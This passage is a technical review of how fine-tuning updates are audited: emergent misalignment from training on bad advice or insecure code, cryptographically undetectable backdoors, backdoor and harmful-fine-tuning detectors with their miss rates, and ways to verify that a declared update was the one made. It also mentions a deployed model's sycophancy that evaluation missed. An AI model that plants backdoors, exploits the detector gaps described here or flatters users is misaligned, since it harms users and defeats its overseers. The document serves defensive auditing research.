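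Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write both correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not, so the content of the answers matters. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training was affected about as strongly, so the fine-tuning did more than undo safety training.

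### Rank-one adapters

According to Domingues and colleagues, Turner and colleagues showed later in 2025 that a single rank-one adapter is enough to cause broad misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the setup on Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice and got the same result. The setup uses a scaling factor of 256 for the adapter, so the adapter's low rank does not imply a small norm.

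Rao and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct the model, and a second round of bad advice then failed to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the team matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Reports of quick repairs should therefore be read with caution, including Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

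Drake and Eberstadt compared adapters of different ranks by training Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code from the original experiment. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned replies to the eight questions and how often it produced insecure code.

| What training could change | Misaligned replies (%) | Insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Rank-8 adapter | 7.4 | 3.2 |
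| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| All weights | 0.1 | 9.9 |

A rule that allowed only updates of the lowest rank would have let through the most harmful of these five and blocked the least harmful. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity for a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a malicious tendency that the model already has. But the higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data better, so how much each adapter learned may explain part of the pattern.

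The comparison of ranks comes from one training run per rank, and smaller models in the same family showed no such pattern. The difference between adapters and full fine-tuning is better supported. Over four further runs with insecure code, 3.4% of replies were misaligned with rank-32 adapters and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, compared with about 0.1% for adapters trained on secure code. In one of the four runs, however, the adapter trained on insecure code was no worse than its control. After training on bad medical advice, the two methods gave similar rates, 25.1% with an adapter and 22.1% with full fine-tuning, compared with at most 1% after good medical advice.

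They also tested whether the size of the update mattered by penalizing distance from the original weights during full fine-tuning. The strongest penalty eliminated the insecure code, but the share of misaligned replies stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%. Full fine-tuning without the penalty had not misaligned the model, so the test shows only that shrinking the update doesn't cause misalignment. It doesn't show whether limiting the update's size would prevent misalignment where full fine-tuning does cause it, as with the medical advice.

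### What predicts the spread

The training data and the original model might predict how broadly an update changes behavior, even if the update's form doesn't. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran 822 real chat prompts through models before fine-tuning and measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's reply tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, at whichever layer gave the best result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterward.

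An overseer could use such a forecast to choose test prompts before anyone trains the update. The forecast ranks prompts by risk but doesn't give the rate of misaligned replies. Misalignment also depends on the format of the training data. When Li and colleagues changed the format, for instance from advice to code, but kept the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

Evidence is mixed on whether all misaligned models share one internal direction that an auditor could look for. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona component active in every misaligned version of GPT-4o they examined, and its activity sometimes indicated a problem before sampled replies did. Results from open models provide less support for a shared direction. When Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice,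 the copy became more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions for four datasets and found substantial overlap in only one pair.

How much an update changes behavior depends heavily on the original model. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets, using rank-32 adapters and the same recipe throughout, and tested each on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehavior. They scored each change as a share of the largest possible increase in misbehavior. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001. Scores had no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since its results on ordinary tasks fell by nearly 7 points. In Qwen3.8-27B, the adapters could change attention in only 16 of 64 layers, which may have limited their effect. Training on harmless answers to the same prompts produced almost no change.

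The same experiments show how much a short test can miss. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Among pairs of updates with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehavior.

### Trusting the features as well as the fit

Testers can find emergent misalignment by asking a model the right questions, but they may not be able to find a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only on inputs that carry a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a classifier over random features can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even given the complete network and its training data. The proof assumes that no efficient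 algorithm can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is similar to the assumptions cryptographers rely on when they design encryption.

*In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (Quanta Magazine, 2023) describes networks in which training adjusts only the final layer. A refitted head has the same structure, and both ACIL and RanPAC pass their features through a fixed random layer before the head. An auditor who recomputes the head from its features and targets can confirm that the developer fitted it correctly, but that check wouldn't detect a backdoor in the features. Comparing the candidate with the incumbent wouldn't expose the backdoor either if both use the same frozen layers. The auditor has to either trust the features or find out how the developer produced them.

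The theorem covers simple networks. In 2023, Quanta Magazine described whether it extends to deep networks, where training changes every layer, as an open question. The theorem also rules out only detection, so a defender may still be able to remove any backdoors from a network without knowing whether it has them.

### Reading an update from one page

Most backdoors don't have cryptographic protection, and they may leave marks in the weights. A simple update should be easier to audit for such marks. A rank-one change consists of two vectors, so an auditor can list everything it adds to a layer. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes across many directions. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) examined three such updates during development, and the 16 strongest directions typically held only 15–19% of the squared size of the change to a feed-forward matrix.

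Bulut's method, published in November 2026, turns the difference between two sets of weights into one page of text. A script compares the strongest directions of change with the model's vector for each token to find which words they involve. It also feeds words from example answers through the last feed-forward layer, before and after the update, and lists the words that the new version favors more. The page shows how often the same entries occur in harmless updates. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then reads the page and a short description of the update's intended effect.

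Bulut tested this on fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small model. The main backdoor made the model write code that contacted the wrong internet host whenever the request contained a certain phrase. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and correctly described the problem in each. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%). After Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the backdoor, the reviewer flagged none of the 47. When the description permitted the change of host, it flagged one. This kind of reviewer can therefore compare an update with its declared purpose, which a general measure of change can't do.

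The language model may have contributed little, however. A short rule-based script that looked for unfamiliar words in web addresses also caught 40 of the 47, though it raised 26 false alarms. On a wider set of comparisons, the language model averaged 92.8% accuracy and the script averaged 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Running the models worked better than reading the weights. Bulut had the old and new models each process six example answers, then listed the words that the update made more likely. From that list, the same reviewer caught 46 of the 47. On low-rank adapters, reading the weights found none of 48 backdoors, while checking the model's outputs found 41. The adapters changed only attention layers, which left half of the page empty. Reading the weights therefore failed on the updates with the simplest form, although a page designed for adapters might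 do better.

The method also depends on anticipating the right kind of backdoor. It found most redirections to other hosts, but only 2 of 16 harmful updates of kinds that another language model had proposed. Bulut did not test the method against attackers who knew how it worked.

### A trace of harmful fine-tuning

In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect a broader property, whether someone had trained a model to comply with harmful requests. Their method, TRACE, treats a whole update as one long list of numbers. The auditor first makes her own reference updates to the same base model, training some on harmful compliance and others on refusals or ordinary tasks. She averages the harmful ones into μ_C and the others into μ_N. She then finds the non-negative c and n that bring c·μ_C + n·μ_N closest to the unknown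 update. The score is c/(c + n), so a best fit with 0.3 of the harmful average and 0.9 of the other gives a score of 0.25.

In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the score rose with the share of harmful examples in the training data, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. The same was true of models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Bao and colleagues then trained pairs of updates on identical prompts, with harmful answers in one and refusals in the other. Only the harmful answers raised the score, so it reflects the behavior the model learned and not just the prompts in its training data.

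The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen harmful update above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. TRACE scored 0.988 on the matched pairs and 0.9998 on unfamiliar data. Oddly, it did worst, at 0.911, on the data most like its references. The norm of the update scored only 0.64 to 0.74 in the same tests, so an overseer who judged updates by their size would do better than chance but would often be wrong.

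These figures don't give a false-alarm rate, which depends on where the auditor sets the threshold. Choosing a threshold may be hard, because the learning rate and other training choices can shift the scores even when their order stays the same. TRACE also detects only what its references represent. On backdoors triggered by a particular word, it scored 0.232, so it usually ranked the backdoored updates as less harmful than the clean ones. Adding examples of that backdoor to the references raised the score to 0.721.

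### Detection rates and false alarms

Bulut also summarizes other attempts to audit models. Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two language models examine checkpoints in which a few edited neurons formed a backdoor. The language models could run the checkpoints and inspect their weights. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read the raw weights of toy networks with about 2,000 parameters. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an auditing agent the training data and let it question both the original and fine-tuned models. The agent did not read the weights. The table compares their results with Bulut's.

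| Method and target | Harmful models flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One-page weight summary, full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| One-page weight summary, adapters | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Output comparison, full fine-tunes | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 |
| Output comparison, adapters | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra with tools, edited neurons | 73% of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with tools, edited neurons | 56% of 114 | 2 of 103 |
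| Trained weight reader, toy networks | 94% | 20% |
| Agent with training data and queries | 56.2% | 1% |

The rows differ too much in models and backdoors to be ranked. Some of the low false-alarm rates are also less reassuring than they look. GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 unedited checkpoints, so it cleared none. Bulut notes that another audit, which Hurtado (2026) designed to find models stripped of their refusals, has a weight signal that responds to any low-rank edit. If an overseer required low-rank updates, every update would trigger this signal.

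Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. If one update in 1,000 had a backdoor and the one-page summary performed as well as in Bulut's main test, about one flag in 27 would be correct. A developer could examine 27 flagged updates by hand, but updates that pass would still need behavioral tests, because the method missed 7 of the 47 backdoors it was designed to find.

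## What do models lose if updates must be analytic?

Restricting updates to analytic forms hurts performance only slightly when the frozen model already represents what a new task needs, but a lot when it doesn't. On ordinary text classification, closed-form methods score within a point or two of the best fine-tuning. For long replies, reasoning and multi-step work, researchers know of no closed-form method, so developers would have to keep using gradient descent.

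### What a linear head cannot learn

Exclusive-or is the standard example of a task that a linear head can't solve. It has two inputs, each 1 or −1, and the target is 1 if they differ and −1 if they match.

| First input | Second input | Target | Product of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Least squares starts by multiplying each input by its target and adding up the rows. For the first input the sum is −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, and for the second it is −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. Both weights are therefore zero, and the head scores every row 0. A different loss wouldn't help, because under any linear rule, even one with a constant term, the scores of the two rows where the inputs agree have the same sum as the scores of the two rows where they differ. Exclusive-or requires the first sum to be negative and the second to be positive.

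Adding the product of the two inputs as a third feature lets the head get all four rows right. Least squares gives the product a weight of −1 (or −0.8 with a ridge penalty of λ = 1) and each raw input a weight of zero.

The frozen layers can supply such a feature without anyone planning it. Two ReLU units that compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂) add up to 2 when the inputs agree and 0 when they differ, and the head can compute the answer from that sum. This is one reason methods such as ACIL first pass their features through a wide random layer. Random features help much less when the answer depends on whether an odd number of twenty inputs are −1, because the head then needs the product of all twenty, which is one of 1,048,576 possible products. Training the earlier layers lets a network build features it lacks, although this one is known to be hard for gradient descent too.

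Linearized fine-tuning lets the developer combine far more features, one for each weight in the network, but the current weights also determine those features. So how much a model loses from an analytic update depends mostly on what it learned before the developer froze it, and developers have to measure the loss for each task.

### Closed-form classifiers on a frozen encoder

The most thorough measurement for text classification is *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, November 2026). They used RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer language model trained to fill in blanks in text, and never changed its weights. Their program runs each text through the model once unaltered and 16 more times inside templates such as "It was ___", where the model's scores for suitable words give a first guess at the answer. The program collects 216 sets of internal numbers from the top 12 layers,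 fits 113 candidate heads by formula, and uses held-out predictions to choose the best head or an average of several.

They compared this with full fine-tuning, rank-8 adapters, and prompt-based fine-tuning, which trains all the weights through one of the templates. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last-layer head is a logistic regression on the model's final layer, without templates. The final column gives the closed-form program's lead over prompt-based fine-tuning, in points.

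| Datasets | Labels | Last-layer head | Closed-form program | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | Lead over prompt-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 development | 512 | 87.21 | 93.77 | 93.22 | 93.42 | −0.08 |
| 11 development | 8,192 | 91.32 | 94.99 | 94.65 | 94.63 | −0.09 |
| 6 held-out | 512 | 63.00 | 70.74 | 70.21 | 69.61 | −0.51 |
| 6 held-out | 8,192 | 69.52 | 73.89 | 74.28 | 73.68 | −1.30 |

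The last-layer head, which most resembles the refitted heads in most of the analytic-learning literature, trails full fine-tuning by 3 to 7 points. The closed-form program recovers nearly all of that difference by using more layers and more phrasings of the question, so much of what the last-layer head misses was already in the frozen model. With only 16 labels per class, the program averaged 90.03% on the development datasets, clearly ahead of full fine-tuning (84.71%) and adapters (86.24%) but again slightly behind prompt-based fine-tuning (90.50%).

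The development results overstate how well the method compares, because Uddin and colleagues scored eight versions of the recipe on the development test sets but gave the competing methods one fixed protocol. The held-out datasets are a cleaner check, but there are only six, so the small differences from full fine-tuning and adapters could be chance. The 1.30-point deficit against prompt-based fine-tuning is better established, with a 90% interval of 0.64 to 1.96 points. The recipe also did worse on another encoder, BERT-large, where it trailed full fine-tuning and adapters by 0.46 to 1.72 points. All the tasks were in English and had 2 to 14 classes.

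The closed-form program can do worse than training when the needed feature is missing or hard to read, as on the grammar task CoLA, one of the held-out datasets. The frozen model's initial predictions were right 45.1% of the time, while always answering "acceptable" would have scored 69.1%. With 512 labels or more, every trained method beat the program. Uddin and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap to prompt-based fine-tuning comes from the part of training that changes the representation itself. They didn't test this directly, but 27 other ideas for improving the program, including closed-form edits to the encoder's weights, failed to close the gap.

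The program moves much of the work from training to use. Each prediction takes 17 passes through the encoder, while a fine-tuned model needs one. On a sentiment task, fitting still took 2.3 times as long as a tuned fine-tuning run with 512 labels and 4.8 times as long with 8,192. Some selected heads also have to keep features of all the training examples. These features took up 7.2 GB for one task with 8,192 labels, compared with 1.4 GB for a complete fine-tuned copy of the model.

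In return, the result is reproducible. When Uddin and colleagues repeated 23 configurations on the same hardware and software, all 73 prediction files were identical. Ridge regression also lets an auditor calculate exactly how one training example affected a single head, but choosing among 113 heads weakens this advantage. Removing an example may change which heads the program selects, and the leave-one-out formula for a single head doesn't account for that.

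### Solving an adapter for every block

Reading a frozen model in more ways can't create a feature the model doesn't compute. In *LoCA*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to change the features themselves by formula. Their method adds an adapter to each block of a language model and solves for each adapter by ridge regression.

The adapter takes the block's input, compresses it to 32 numbers with a fixed random matrix A, and multiplies those by a second matrix B, which the method has to find. Given a target for the block's output, finding B is ridge regression with 32 features. Setting that target is hard because the training data only give the right answer at the end of the network. Ordinary training works backward through all the layers at every step to find how each block should change. LoCA does this once, on a sample of data, and fits a matrix F for each block that predicts the desired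 change from e, the error at the final layer. The target for a block with output h is h − ηFe, where η sets the size of the step. In each of up to 40 rounds, the method runs the model forward and solves for every B. It keeps the version with the lowest loss on held-out data, or the original model if no version improves on it.

Xia and colleagues tested LoCA on five tasks, covering sentiment, yes-or-no questions, science questions and sentence completion, with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. LoCA had a lower loss than a gradient-trained adapter in 16 of the 25 combinations of task and model, but its accuracy results were less favorable. In 22 of the 23 combinations with a meaningful comparison, LoCA achieved only part of the gradient-trained adapter's improvement over the original model, typically about 84% of it. In the remaining two of the 25, both yes-or-no questions on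 the largest models, the gradient-trained adapter made accuracy much worse (in one case it fell from 85.2% to 36.4%), while LoCA slightly improved it. Most of these figures come from single runs, and the gradient-trained adapter may not have had the best settings where it failed so badly.

### Why exact pieces don't make an exact whole

Each of LoCA's solutions is the unique best answer to its own regression problem, but each problem assumes that the other adapters stay fixed, so the solutions can fail when installed together. For example, the two-weight network f = a·b·x might start at a = b = 1, with x = 1 and a target output of 2. The exact solution for each weight, with the other held at 1, is 2. Installing both solutions gives an output of 4. In the next round, the exact solution for each weight, with the other held at 2, is 1, so installing both returns the output to 1. The output keeps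 alternating between 1 and 4 and never reaches 2.

Solving for a first and then for b with the new a would have worked here, and LoCA can update its blocks in that order, though this takes more computation. Small steps also help. But the targets are approximate too. On the calibration data, the direction that F predicted had a cosine of 0.3 to 0.5 with the true gradient, so it was off by roughly 60 to 73 degrees. This error may grow as the model moves away from the state in which the developer calibrated it. And an adapter with only 32 features and a penalty on its size generally can't match even the approximate target. Xia and colleagues therefore claim no guarantee for the whole update, and the model's loss can rise from one round to the next.

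For an auditor, a LoCA update is more like a very short training run than a refitted head. She can repeat its 40 rounds if she has the same data, random matrices and processing order, but she can't compute the final weights from the data with a single formula.

### Where no formula is known

Ridge regression needs a target for every example before it starts. Developers usually can't supply these targets when they want a model to solve long problems or operate software, so they use reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each reply the model writes. The score doesn't show which of several thousand tokens were responsible for it. The training data also change, because the updated model writes new replies for each round. A closed-form solution would require sums over replies that the model can't write until it has been updated with that solution.

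Long-form writing has a similar problem, even when the developer has good examples to imitate, because the model's own earlier tokens become its input. Xia and colleagues list long-form generation among the things LoCA's tests didn't cover.

The closest thing to a formula for reasoning comes from observing training runs. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) studied models learning mathematics by reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. Each weight matrix changed almost entirely along one rank-one direction, and the distance it moved along that direction grew almost linearly with the number of training steps. The paper's method estimates this direction from the first 125 steps, then calculates what the weights would be at step 500 or 1,000 without further training. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also tests whether later weights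 and logits can be predicted from earlier ones.

An overseer could use this to calculate a later candidate from an early checkpoint, and perhaps test it before the developer decides whether to continue. But the first 125 steps still require gradient descent, and they determine the direction. Behavior also may not change linearly even if the weights do.

### How much do low-rank adapters give up?

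A developer who can't solve for an update may still be able to bound its effect by restricting its form, for example to an adapter of limited rank and size. Researchers have often compared adapters with full fine-tuning, which gives some idea of how much performance is lost by limiting rank. But they trained all these adapters with gradients and didn't cap their size to guarantee anything about behavior, so a bounded adapter might do worse.

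Low-rank updates seem to lose almost no performance in reinforcement learning on mathematics. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) reports that adapters matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, because this kind of training conveys little information. If each graded reply provides about one bit, right or wrong, then 10,000 problems with 32 replies each provide 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters. In supervised training, every token of an example carries information. Adapters still matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but learned less efficiently once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

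Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took this much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained only a handful of numbers and used fixed matrices to spread their effect across the whole network. With 13 trained parameters, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 76% to 91% on school mathematics problems. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full training.

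The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates what the model learned, since the paper's broader comparison lists the untrained model at 88.2% on the same school problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. They tested only mathematics, and Llama models responded less to such tiny updates. Still, 26 bytes were enough to change how a model reasons, which is a problem for any rule that treats small updates as minor.

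Results are less consistent for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, trained models on example conversations that followed a flowchart, with steps such as gathering a traveler's preferences, offering destinations and confirming a booking. Another language model played the customer, and a judge model scored from 1 to 5 how well the trained model followed the procedure.

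| Procedure | Steps in the flowchart | Rank-32 adapter | Rank-128 adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom support | 14 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Travel booking | 14 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

The travel adapters finished at least 95% of their conversations, but often skipped decisions or required information. The rank-32 adapter predicted held-out conversations better than the fully fine-tuned model, with a loss of 0.81 against 0.89, so an auditor who checked only the loss would have preferred the worse agent. Dennis and colleagues analyzed the weight changes from full fine-tuning and found that the 128 strongest directions in each matrix accounted for only 43–51% of the squared size of the change on average.

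That doesn't prove the task needs a high-rank update, because full fine-tuning may spread its changes more widely than necessary. The training settings may also have hurt the larger adapters. Thinking Machines multiplied an adapter's output by a smaller number as its rank grew, which kept the best learning rate about the same, whereas Dennis and colleagues used the same multiplier and learning rate at every rank. This could explain why the travel scores fell at higher ranks, but it doesn't easily explain the score of 2.50 at rank 16, where both recipes use the same multiplier.

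Other studies of agents favor adapters. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to call software tools with the right arguments. A rank-32 adapter beat full fine-tuning on all three datasets, by 88.0% to 80.4% on one of them. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) stored a skill for configuring automated software builds in an adapter, and raising its rank from 16 to 32 brought no improvement. Producing a correct tool call is a much shorter task than steering a customer through 55 steps, so these results don't contradict the insurance result.

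Some of the disagreement probably comes from tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared an adapter with full fine-tuning on classifying unsafe prompts, and the result was inconclusive until the researchers chose better learning rates. The adapter then scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, equivalent to within a point. The adapter's rank also matters. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that adapters matched full training at absorbing new knowledge once their rank was high enough. In *SRPO* (2026), a method for teaching long-horizon reasoning, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on competition mathematics. Low-rank updates therefore often lose little accuracy, though low rank doesn't by itself make an update analytic.

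### Dividing the work

Developers could use analytic updates for frequent, limited changes, such as adding categories to a classifier, correcting facts or deleting training examples. Classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs look like the best candidates, since they make single decisions from features that a frozen model often already has. Developers could keep gradient training for occasional large changes, such as new reasoning skills, agent behavior and conversational style, and run a full evaluation after each one.

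Developers can also use gradient training and analytic solutions for different parts of one model. In *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, Fanì and Ersoy (2026) started with several language models that had learned different subjects by gradient training. They combined these into a mixture of experts, a network in which small linear routers each pick one of several feed-forward layers for each token. They computed the routers' weights by ridge regression, with each text's subject as the target. In one test on reasoning tasks, the combined model averaged 104% of the separate experts' performance in their own subjects. To add or remove an expert, a developer adds or subtracts its contribution to the sums stored for the regression and solves again. Only the first router is an exact ridge solution for the network in use. The inputs to later routers depend on the choices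 of earlier ones, and the method fits the later routers as if those choices had always been right. Solving the routers one after another avoids this approximation, but it brought negligible benefit.

Developers need a rule for deciding whether to make an update analytically or by training. The number of changed parameters is a poor guide, as the 26-byte update shows. A developer could try the closed-form solution first and measure its accuracy on held-out examples. If accuracy falls well short, as it did on CoLA, the task probably requires new features, and the update should go through training and full evaluation. High accuracy shows only that the update works, so the developer still has to check for changes outside the declared scope.

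*Can AI Mature a Model's Geometry?* (2026) describes a procedure with some of these checks built in. The procedure writes ridge-regression edits into a language model but changes no matrix by more than 10% of its size. It tests each proposed edit temporarily before altering the weights. If the written edit then breaks a limit, the procedure restores the old weights and tries again at half and then a quarter of the strength.

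Adapters may also do cumulative damage, as successive fact edits did. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that adapter training, unlike full fine-tuning, adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, and that these directions cause forgetting. According to the paper, the harm should grow as developers fine-tune a model repeatedly. A working division therefore also needs a limit on drift, beyond which developers must run a new full evaluation.

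Each full retraining also creates work for a developer who uses analytic updates. She needs the old examples again to recompute the sums for a refitted head, and she has to repeat any edits to facts that the new model gets wrong, using new keys and new target values.

Under the division, the most consequential updates would still depend on full evaluation. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, would have gone to full evaluation, which missed its sycophancy at the time. Developers could anchor such updates to the incumbent model, but they would lose some of the intended gains and still couldn't certify open-ended chat. Analytic updates could still help indirectly if they reduce the number of releases that need full evaluation, since evaluators would have more time for each one.

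## How can an outsider verify that the declared update was the one made?

An outsider can verify a refitted head by substituting its weights into the equation they are supposed to solve. Most gradient-trained updates have no such equation, so the outsider needs a cryptographic proof of the training or has to repeat some of it. Evaluators need to confirm that an update was analytic before they skip a full evaluation on that basis.

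This kind of verification checks whether the declared data and rule produced the weights, but it doesn't establish how the model behaves. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) simulated a provider who commits to poisoned training data and then trains on it exactly as agreed. The audit detected none of these cases, because the training matched the record. Verifying the process still helps in assessing behavior, since any test or calculation done on the declared update then applies to the deployed one.

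### Checking a head without refitting it

The weights of a ridge head are the only solution to (ΦᵀΦ + λI)W = ΦᵀY, so an auditor who confirms that the weights satisfy this equation knows they are right, however the developer found them. In the earlier two-feature example, the matrix on the left has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the weights are (0.75, −0.25). Multiplying them gives 3 × 0.75 − 0.25 = 2 and 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, which matches ΦᵀY = (2, 0).

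The auditor can check W without building the matrix, because the equation can be rearranged as λW = Φᵀ(Y − ΦW). She multiplies each example's features by the head's error on that example, adds up the results, and compares the total with λW. In the worked example, the errors are 0.25 on (1,0), −0.75 on (0,1) and 0.5 on (1,1). The total is (0.75, −0.25), which equals W because λ is 1.

For a large head with 10,000 features, 100 classes and 50,000 training examples, building ΦᵀΦ takes about 5 trillion multiplications, while the rearranged check takes about 100 billion. The auditor can reduce that to about 1 billion by multiplying each class's column by a random number, adding the columns and checking only the sum. An error in one column would cancel out only by coincidence. Xia and colleagues timed a similar random check on the product of two large matrices of whole numbers. The check took 50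 milliseconds, while recomputing the product took 47.9 seconds, but the check was only 3.7 times as fast as a quicker method of recomputing.

A failed check can also show what went wrong. Suppose the developer declares only the first two examples but ships the head fitted to all three. The left side of the equation is then (1.5, −0.5) and the right side is (1, −1). The difference, (0.5, 0.5), is the hidden example's features, (1, 1), multiplied by the head's error on it. With several hidden examples, the auditor would see only the sum of their contributions.

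Because of rounding, the two sides never match perfectly, so the auditor needs a tolerance. If the mismatch for one class has length r, that class's weights are at most r/λ from the exact solution, and its score for an input with features of length ‖h‖ is off by at most ‖h‖ · r/λ. With λ = 1, features no longer than 10 and a mismatch of 0.0001, no score is off by more than 0.001. By Usama and Qadir's bound, only decisions where the top score leads by 0.002 or less could differ. A smaller λ requires a smaller mismatch for the same assurance.

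A similar test works for a head trained with logistic loss and a penalty on large weights. The gradient is zero only at the single best solution, so the auditor can compute the gradient at the shipped weights and divide its length by the strength of the penalty to get an upper bound on their distance from that solution. The same test works for a linearized model. It doesn't work for an ordinary deep network, because many different sets of weights can have a gradient near zero and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

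### What the auditor has to be given

An auditor who receives the equation's features and labels as finished tables can check only the last stage of the calculation. To check the features, she needs the frozen network, any random projection that follows it, and the original examples. Running the network on every example may take far more computation than the algebra, so she might recompute a random sample. If 1% of the rows were false, a random sample of 299 would include at least one false row 95% of the time. If only five rows in 50,000 were false, a sample of that size would include one about 3% of the time.

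Before fitting the head, the developer also has to commit to the data, for instance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the data. Otherwise the check proves very little, because for a head with a single score, she could make any weights satisfy the equation by adding one invented row of features with a suitable target. She should also declare λ, or the rule for choosing it, in advance, so that she can't try many values and keep the one whose side effects she prefers.

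Even then, the auditor has to judge whether the labels are true and whether she can trust the frozen layers. She also needs evidence that the file she audited is the one in use. A fingerprint identifies a file, but people who use a model over the internet can't see which file the server is running.

The same check works for a closed-form edit to one layer. With MEMIT, the auditor confirms that Δ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ, but she still has to take the target values as given.

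### Why two honest training runs can disagree

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101. Different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders. When Xia and colleagues multiplied the same matrices on a graphics processor (GPU) and an ordinary processor, 0.04% to 0.2% of the entries differed.

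These differences carry forward from one training step to the next. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that the "deterministic mode" in most training software ensures only that the same machine gives the same answer twice. An auditor with different hardware may still get different weights. She could allow for small differences, but a dishonest provider could then hide many small changes within the tolerance. The systems described below avoid this by requiring exact agreement.

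### Proving a training step without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies such proofs to adapter training. The proof covers the forward pass through the model, the backward pass that computes the gradients, and the resulting change to the adapter.

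The prover first commits to the weights and data with cryptographic codes that hide the numbers but prevent anyone from changing them later. To prove a matrix product, the prover answers a series of random challenges that reduce the claim about the whole product to the value of a formula at one random point. A false product has a negligible chance of passing. This method doesn't work for functions such as softmax, so the prover shows that each pair of input and output values appears in a public table. The proof uses whole numbers in a finite number system, where the order of addition doesn't matter, so there are no rounding differences between machines. The developer also has to train in this arithmetic, or the proof will describe a slightly different update.

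Liao and colleagues tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on a single GPU. Proving one training step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds. Committing to the weights took another 156 to 554 seconds, though the frozen weights presumably need this only once. For the 3-billion-parameter model, proving the step took about 137 times as long as the 0.89 seconds needed to run it without a proof. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of examples, a short run of 100 steps with 32 examples each would take about four and a half days to prove for that model.

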